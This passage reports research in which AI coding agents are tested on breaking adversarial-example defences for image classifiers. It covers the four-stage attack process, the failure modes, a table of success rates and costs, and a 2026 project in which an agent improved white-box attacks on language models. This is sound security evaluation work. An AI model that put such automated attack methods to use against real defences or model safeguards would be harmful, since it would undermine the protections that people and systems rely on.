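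The agent works in four stages. It gets the network to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single-step attack, and then extends that attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful model on research code in the March 2025 version. With it, 31 of the 51 implementations passed the first stage, 22 the second, 13 the third and 11 the last.

Some failures were ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Other failures involved gradient masking. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient based on the sum of the pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When PGD failed because a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the model never found a fix. An evaluator would need to fix this kind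 of failure to test a front-end network or k-Winners-Take-All.

The share of defences broken rose within a few months. The table shows it in per cent, and the later results come from the July 2025 version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Agent | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
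| Several agents combined | 37 | 87 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the defences in research code, so exercises are a poor guide to an agent's success on real code. The attacks were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the March version. All these models are now more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

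In 2026, researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, had a coding agent improve existing white-box attacks on language models, and the new versions clearly outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied using only known techniques, so an agent that is good at modifying existing attacks could plausibly produce stronger attacks on image classifiers too.
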